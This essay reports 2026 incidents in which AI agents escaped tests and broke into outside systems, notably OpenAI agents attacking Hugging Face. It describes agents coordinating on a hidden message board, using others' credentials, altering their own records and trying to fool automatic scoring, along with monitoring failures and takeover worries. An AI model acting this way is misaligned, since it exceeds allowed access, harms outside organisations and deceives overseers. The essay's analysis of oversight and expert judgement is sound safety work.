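Luck played a part in the discovery. The alert of 19 July came from an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had become inactive after 13 July, OpenAI would have had to learn of the break-in some other way, perhaps from Hugging Face, whose investigators had the server name. OpenAI says its staff found an internal breach a day before their exchange with Hugging Face showed them that it reached outside the company. The California complaint simplifies this account by describing OpenAI as claiming to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face.

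Even then, OpenAI took nine days to stop the models. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every job using the persistent model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Better alerts won't solve this problem, because OpenAI already knew the model was dangerous and still had trouble finding every running copy.

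Some earlier incidents took much longer to become public. OpenAI described the unauthorised internet access of 26 May in its talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, ten weeks later. The report of 26 August added that, also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but its agents had misused Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before anyone at Hugging Face publicly raised an alarm.

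### Whether the product safeguards would have worked

OpenAI maintains that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident, and has tested several of them on the agents' behaviour.

The filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But the agents' task was to hack something, and a filter that flags every hacking test can't pick out the one in which the agents have escaped. OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that giving agents the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product, could cut the rate at which they attacked systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100, though this concerns prevention more than noticing. The most relevant experiment, also preliminary, tested "auto-review", a feature in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before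 they take effect. OpenAI tried it on a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

If that result holds up, OpenAI was offering customers closer monitoring of their agents than it applied to its own experimental ones. It had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, and less during research runs, even though those runs involved models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, less safety training. A developer has good reason to switch off a filter that would ruin a test of hacking ability, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, because it doesn't stop the agent from doing its best.

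OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew exactly what the attack looked like when it made this judgement. An earlier alert would also have helped only if people had responded effectively. On 27 June and 5 July the alerts worked and people looked into them, but the tests carried on or soon resumed.

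The company's new rules also cover how staff respond. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In an early case, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had cut the time to recognition from days to minutes in two months, but stopping the run still took about twice as long as its targets allowed.

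### Reconstructing the attack afterwards

OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices, on agreed terms, to study what the agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

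On 8 July OpenAI started tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had a copy of the message board and the records of some 1,300 agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the material.

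Most of the agents' records lacked a small part of their activity, and some broke off early. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 records, about 7%, contained entries that the agents themselves had altered. The alterations the researchers found were all small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They thought tampering with the message board was unlikely but could not be certain, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained access that would have made deletion feasible. The records also included no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

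No one could read so much material, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack used. One of them overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceitfully. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysing agents lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

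On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for known signs of the break-in. On the third they received nearly 1,200, selected by a broader search, and revised their report considerably. They learned that a word appearing throughout the messages, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

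The researchers established fairly well how many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and the order of events. Their remit did not include whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone else. The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to the test, and Hugging Face's investigators came to a similar view. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet won't deter an agent that wants to deceive the scorer. Nobody has explained why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

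The investigation doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of its failure to notice the incident. The agreed scope excluded the company's response to the incident and the events of May and of 19 July, and the researchers did not see the technical report before it was published. The public still has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May, June and early July.

### The other cases of 2026

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious of several. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) adds a case that Meta disclosed. It dates the escapes at all three companies to July and August. That can't be right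 for Anthropic's earliest escape, so the date for Meta may also be when the company disclosed the escape rather than when it happened.

In June, OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to the complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent also wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia was conducting a forensic investigation by the end of September. The case became known for its connection with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

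The latest case came from an experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company, which gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and private test results. Epoch noticed the activity. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the incident, reports that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm.

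| Case | Date of event | Who noticed first | Time to recognition | Time to disclosure | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 9 days from the start | 5 days for the attack, 10 for its source | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Australian government sites, including Medicare | June | Unknown | Unknown | At most about 4 months | Unknown |
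| OpenAI and a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI and an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | Minutes, as alleged | About 5 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months for the earliest tests | Anthropic |
| Meta | July or August, uncertain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Meta |
| Google's Gemini, run by Trajectory Labs, and Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI | Unknown | At most 27 days | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |

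The five-day figure for the chatbot case comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

The German wiki had attracted about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it. Von Arx and other researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

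Other people then began to look, and Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had traced the agents to a dozen more websites. Between May and July, agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. They had also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, leaving one user's access key in a publicly readable log.

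OpenAI was meanwhile searching its own records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among them. The company has about 50 petabytes of data to search and expects the work to take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It told ITPro that it was prioritising the cases with the most severe effects on others, while also examining lesser abuse such as spam (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

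Counts of incidents vary widely because people count different things. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly reported 27 of these cases by the time the state sued. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) gives 28. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, but this total gives little indication of how many were serious.

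The dates show that developers can take days to recognise their own system's work and that the public can wait months to learn of it. Outsiders were important, since an affected organisation noticed first in the Hugging Face and Epoch cases and outside researchers exposed the wiki episode. In the cases where it is clear how the public found out, the source was never a whistleblower. It isn't possible to tell from this whether insiders had little to add, didn't know, or kept quiet.

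A record of this kind includes only incidents that someone has found, so it overrepresents those that did visible damage or left traces on public pages, as the wiki posts did. If an agent copied a file from a poorly monitored server, the incident might never appear. The delays are also likely to look shorter than they are, because a list compiled at the end of 2026 can't include an incident from that year that takes two years to discover.

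In principle, researchers could estimate how many incidents remain undetected from the overlap between independent searches. Suppose a company finds 80 incidents and outsiders find 10, eight of which are also on the company's list. The company has then found 80% of the outsiders' cases. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total would be around 100. But both groups are likely to find the conspicuous cases, so the true total would probably be higher. The calculation would also require the company's full list, and OpenAI had published only about a third of the cases it reported to California.

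### The defence that these were only tests

OpenAI stresses that the July agents ran without its products' safeguards, on tests designed to draw out their full hacking ability, and that the main model was a prototype. It calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In response to the lawsuit, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California was singling the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

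Developers have to test models without safeguards to learn what the models could do in the wrong hands, and a company that stopped doing so would be less likely to recognise a dangerous one. A prototype's behaviour in a hacking test is a poor guide to what customers will experience. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs in a study by the UK AI Security Institute. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorised actions during security tests by agents running on models from both companies.

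Still, the elements of the combination that OpenAI calls rare were fairly common. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its builders had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model for persistence. It also admits that ensuring every problem can be solved in the intended way is difficult in training runs of this size.

Not all the incidents happened during hacking tests. The message board began in May with agents that had routine assignments, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and could not reach a file they needed. The agent that used a chatbot in September was in a training run. These agents may also have lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products, but if so, the company can't explain it by saying it needed to measure how well they could hack.

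The defence is weakest on the delay in noticing. Missing safeguards help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why one team's observation in May didn't reach the leaders in charge of incidents, or why responders who had found the message board on 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI's planned changes include clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run.

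## Whether technical staff judge the danger better than outsiders

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the ExploitGym run, even though they had most of the facts. Hardly anyone outside the company could have been better informed, so access to the evidence doesn't guarantee good judgement.

Employees' access to a model helps most in judging what it can do now, because they can check a belief about its present abilities within days by giving it the task. A forecast of how much next year's models will improve takes a year to check. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe against a run of similar cases, because there are none. Catastrophe also depends on how governments, criminals and rival companies behave, which AI researchers have no special means of predicting.

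We should therefore expect technical staff to have the largest advantage over outsiders when judging what current systems can do, and the smallest when judging the risk of catastrophe. The evidence mostly fits this, although staff can make surprisingly large mistakes even about tools they use every day.

### Staff surveys in system cards

Anthropic has used its employees' opinions as formal evidence about its models. Among other dangers, it tries to rule out a model that can do the work of its own researchers, since such a model might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. By early 2026, its models were scoring at or near the maximum on most of the automated tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on asking staff whether its new model could replace an entry-level researcher.

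| Model | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Five did not at first choose "unlikely"; Anthropic counted none as saying yes after following up |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One thought it already could; four gave it a 50% chance with three months' work on the software around it |

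The Opus 4.6 results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the company published the other two surveys in the same way. The wording changed between surveys, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the Opus 4.6 survey in detail, because Anthropic showed METR the questions. The key question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

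The survey's framing may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model needed a stricter safety level. The main question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But if some people misread a question, others may have misread it in the opposite direction, and Anthropic did not contact them. Correcting errors on only one side lowers the total even if everybody is honest. One of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been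 met, so METR thought it was inaccurate to say that no participant believed it had been met. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Anthropic did not hold such conversations for Mythos Preview. It suspected that they would have lowered the numbers again, but it published the answers unchanged. This was an improvement because readers could see that five of 18 people had not ruled out the possibility.

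METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought the survey and the rest of the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own testing and by the months in which customers had used the model without any credible report of it automating an important field of science. Evidence from customer use is open to everybody, but only after release.

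METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research might speed up enormously. A survey about replacing a researcher completely could miss this.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He was alarmed that the company had relied on an employee survey to go ahead with the release when its usual methods could no longer rule the danger out. He still thought the release was right and that other companies' systems were worse. When Mythos Preview came out, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's evidence was compatible with the model being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had asked whether the evidence showed that the model had crossed the threshold, while he wanted to know whether it ruled this out.

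More respondents would have helped a little, and Anthropic can reach many more of its staff. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers about their work with AI and interviewed 53. But a larger sample mainly reduces random error. If most staff share a mistaken impression, surveying ten times as many will give the same wrong answer with greater statistical confidence.

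As of September 2026, Anthropic still described its latest model, Mythos 5.1, as much less capable than its human researchers and engineers.

### How well people judge their own speed

METR had a particular reason to distrust the survey, because experienced developers in a randomised trial it ran in 2025 had misjudged whether AI was helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial.

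Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for several years. Researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers knew the work, used the tools themselves and gave their second estimate after finishing. They still thought the tools had saved them time when the tools had slowed them down, perhaps because waiting for a model and correcting its output feels easier than writing code. The outsiders METR asked for a forecast did worse. Economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

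The trial is weak evidence about how useful AI is now, because it was small, the developers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools date from early 2025. METR began a larger trial later that year and published results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now seemed to finish about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. The follow-up suggests that the slowdown has disappeared, but it gives much less reason to think that people have become good at estimating the gain.

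Staff estimates have since grown much larger. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Yet METR's best estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

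The two figures can both be right. Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, which consists of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has made the related argument that growth in the amount of code Anthropic produces need not mean an equal gain in research, though some of his colleagues disagree.

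A company can avoid much of this trouble by asking its staff for specific examples of the model's failures. A claim like "It makes me four times as productive" is hard to check, but if an engineer says that the model fabricated a result and defended it when challenged, someone else can read the transcript. Anthropic included examples of shortcomings alongside its staff survey for Mythos Preview. It also gave METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, which METR counted as useful additional evidence.

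### Engineers, managers and the Challenger disaster

Staff also differ among themselves about danger. The best-known case comes from the American space agency NASA, whose shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the disaster, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones.

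NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of earlier rockets did not support this estimate. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes, Feynman thought a mature rocket might fail once in 50 flights, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

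Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging these rings, but this happened on the second flight, in 1981, and on several later ones. Each time the shuttle returned, and engineers analysed the damage, set limits on how much they would tolerate, and found reasons to fly again. The worst erosion in one case had gone a third of the way through a ring, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through under its first lorry, that would not show that the bridge was three times as strong as it needed to be.

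The 24 safe flights before the disaster were weak evidence about whether the engineers or the managers were right. At the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns is 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is almost 100%. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right before the first flight should have favoured the managers by only about 56% to 44% after the 24th. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights could rule out only a risk above roughly one in eight. The damaged rings were much better evidence than the safe landings, but the landings led people to treat the damage as routine.

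The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the cold might stiffen the boosters' O-rings. NASA officials challenged them. Thiokol's managers then conferred, and one told another to put on his management hat. They reversed the recommendation.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers were less reliable judges of the danger than they appeared. They had helped write the analyses that made each new level of damage to the shuttle's booster O-rings acceptable. She called this the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to regard as normal something that its own rules once treated as a fault. On her account, no one had to suppress a warning or break a rule, because the whole group's idea of normal had shifted over several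 years. An outsider seeing the damaged rings for the first time might have been more alarmed than anyone who worked with them.

The engineers were more accurate, since the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Even they may have underestimated the risk in the early years. A later NASA analysis put the risk on the first few flights at around one in nine.

AI companies risk making the same mistake with near misses, because an agent that escapes a test and does no harm can lead staff to expect later escapes to be harmless too. A lack of past disasters is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle, because each new model is more capable than the last. But NASA's division between worried engineers and relaxed managers doesn't fully apply to AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow the improvement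 of its models.

### Specialists against practised forecasters

NASA's estimates concerned a single machine with a flight record. AI's effects on the world over decades are harder to predict, and the US-based Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether expertise helps.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The specialists worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or extinction risks in general. They could qualify by having published or worked in their field, and did not need to have worked for an AI company. Participants first made forecasts alone, then spent months discussing them in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential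 Risks* (2023).

| Event by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The specialists thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the other group did. The two groups argued for months and could read each other's reasons, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

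The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared forecasts with events for the shorter-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across these questions, which covered several fields. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more severely.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
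|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, specialists had given these outcomes a probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. Knowing the field helped in predicting how fast AI abilities would grow, though even the specialists had thought each outcome unlikely.

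The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the short-term results don't show that the specialists are closer to the truth about extinction. Someone can predict a test score correctly and still be wrong about whether a system with that score would try to harm people, whether it could, and whether anyone would stop it. The superforecasters' poor predictions on AI benchmarks weaken their case to the extent that it depended on slow progress, but don't show how much of the remaining disagreement they should concede.

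In 2025 the institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work at AI companies, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the early rounds, experts predicted much faster progress than the public did, but slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Experts and superforecasters differed fairly little, and where they disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. The forecasts of experts who work at AI companies did not differ systematically from those of the other experts.

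That is mild evidence against a large advantage for people inside AI companies. But people in the industry don't necessarily know about the most advanced unreleased models, and the more distant predictions can't be scored yet.

Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date moved to 2116. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

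No published record appears to score the forecasts of a frontier developer's employees as a group. Individual leaders do make dated predictions. Shibu quotes Amodei as saying in March 2025 that AI would be writing all the code for software engineers within a year. But a few remarks that journalists happened to report can't replace a set of questions fixed in advance and put to every employee. Signatures on an employees' open letter, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, can't either, because people may decline to sign out of either fear or disagreement.

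The material for a proper comparison of staff and outsiders' judgement may already exist. Anthropic showed METR internal forecasts of how a future model would perform. If developers published such forecasts alongside the results after releasing the models, outsiders could see how often staff were right and whether they tended to overestimate or underestimate the models.

### Outsiders who saw the inside evidence

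Another way to measure insiders' advantage is to give outsiders the same evidence and see whether they change their minds. METR has done this several times with Anthropic.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It saw an unredacted draft and agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, but asked for more analysis in places (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It reviewed the staff survey in May. The private material again lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not by enough for METR to do without outside evidence.

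Outside reviewers had varying levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August 2026 report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company with a veto might block a harsher review.

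METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most thorough comparison. It reports on an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 staff. Two of its researchers worked closely with METR throughout.

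METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually yields diminishing returns. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment came to believe that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. An index combining many test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty.

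In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that other well-informed outsiders had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi argues that nobody should have been surprised, since people with inside information had been saying openly that progress was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5.

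On this question, insiders appear to have been right sooner. People usually discount a company's claims about its products because it gains from making them sound impressive, and some outsiders probably discounted too much. However, METR had to rely on data Anthropic had collected and on help from Anthropic's researchers, so an error in the company's understanding could have carried over into METR's judgment. METR's view of what might hold progress back also changed several times as it received more detail, so it had little confidence in its final view.

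METR's review of Anthropic's public statements was more critical. In its public report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

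The public statement was probably true, but it left out the important uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both organisations had looked at much the same evidence and differed mainly over how to describe a borderline case.

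Readers can't easily settle that difference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

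Outsiders with access can also find faults that the staff have missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar success. The companies' engineers knew these systems far better, but the outsiders were there specifically to break them.

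Ajeya Cotra, an experienced outsider and one of the three investigators, changed her mind even more during the Hugging Face investigation. She later described how wrong her expectations had been. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several others. When she read that agents left notes for each other, she thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries that an agent writes for its own later use. She had expected the agents to be after the test answers. She was also surprised that some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. The investigators found the altered records only on their second-to-last day.

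Before the investigation, she knew only what any attentive member of the public could know, and she thought the models' behaviour was much milder than it was. She corrected that view within days of reading the records. This is strong evidence that outsiders who have only a company's early statements can badly misjudge what its models do.

Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. She presented this as her personal view. Some readers asked how such an operation could lead to control of a country. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task and hid information because it helped.

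Cotra's access to the transcripts gives her a large advantage over her readers in knowing how many agents took part and what they wrote. The transcripts can't show how far the world is from a takeover, because nobody knows what steps would lead there, so her advantage in estimating that is much smaller. Her estimate still deserves more weight than a guess by someone who hasn't studied the case.

### Biases on both sides

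Insiders are not a random sample of people who understand AI. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 engineers are very worried about AI, and that a tenth of them take jobs in AI safety, compared with a hundredth of the others. The safety teams would then have ten very worried people and nine others, so more than half of the staff responsible for judging the danger would be very worried even if none of them had seen any private evidence. Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. About 42% of the specialists in the 2022 tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

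Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because people who think building frontier AI is reckless may refuse to join a developer, and employees who lose confidence in the work may leave. A survey of current staff misses both groups. These opposing effects make it hard to predict whether the average employee is more or less worried than an equally knowledgeable outsider.

Money is a more obvious source of bias. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which could lose value if the public came to see the products as dangerous. In early November 2026 Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what might be the largest offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But investors may also welcome news that a model is extremely capable. Employees therefore have a financial incentive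 to rate a model's abilities high and its risks low, and a claim that departs from this pattern is less likely to result from that incentive.

Colleagues also influence one another. Sixteen employees who use the same tools, read the same internal messages and eat lunch together don't provide 16 independent opinions. After watching a model improve quickly for a year, they may all expect it to keep improving. They may also underrate what it could do for someone using it differently, because they have all seen it fail at the same task. As with the engineers Vaughan studied, a shared culture can also make an alarming sign seem ordinary.

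Outsiders' chief weakness is that their information is old. The Indian Express reports that three of the models behind METR's findings were unreleased, and that Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed much, apart from one jump, but that the internal models made that position untenable. Companies can also use far more computing power to run a model than an ordinary customer can, so even an outsider with the same model may not see everything it can do.

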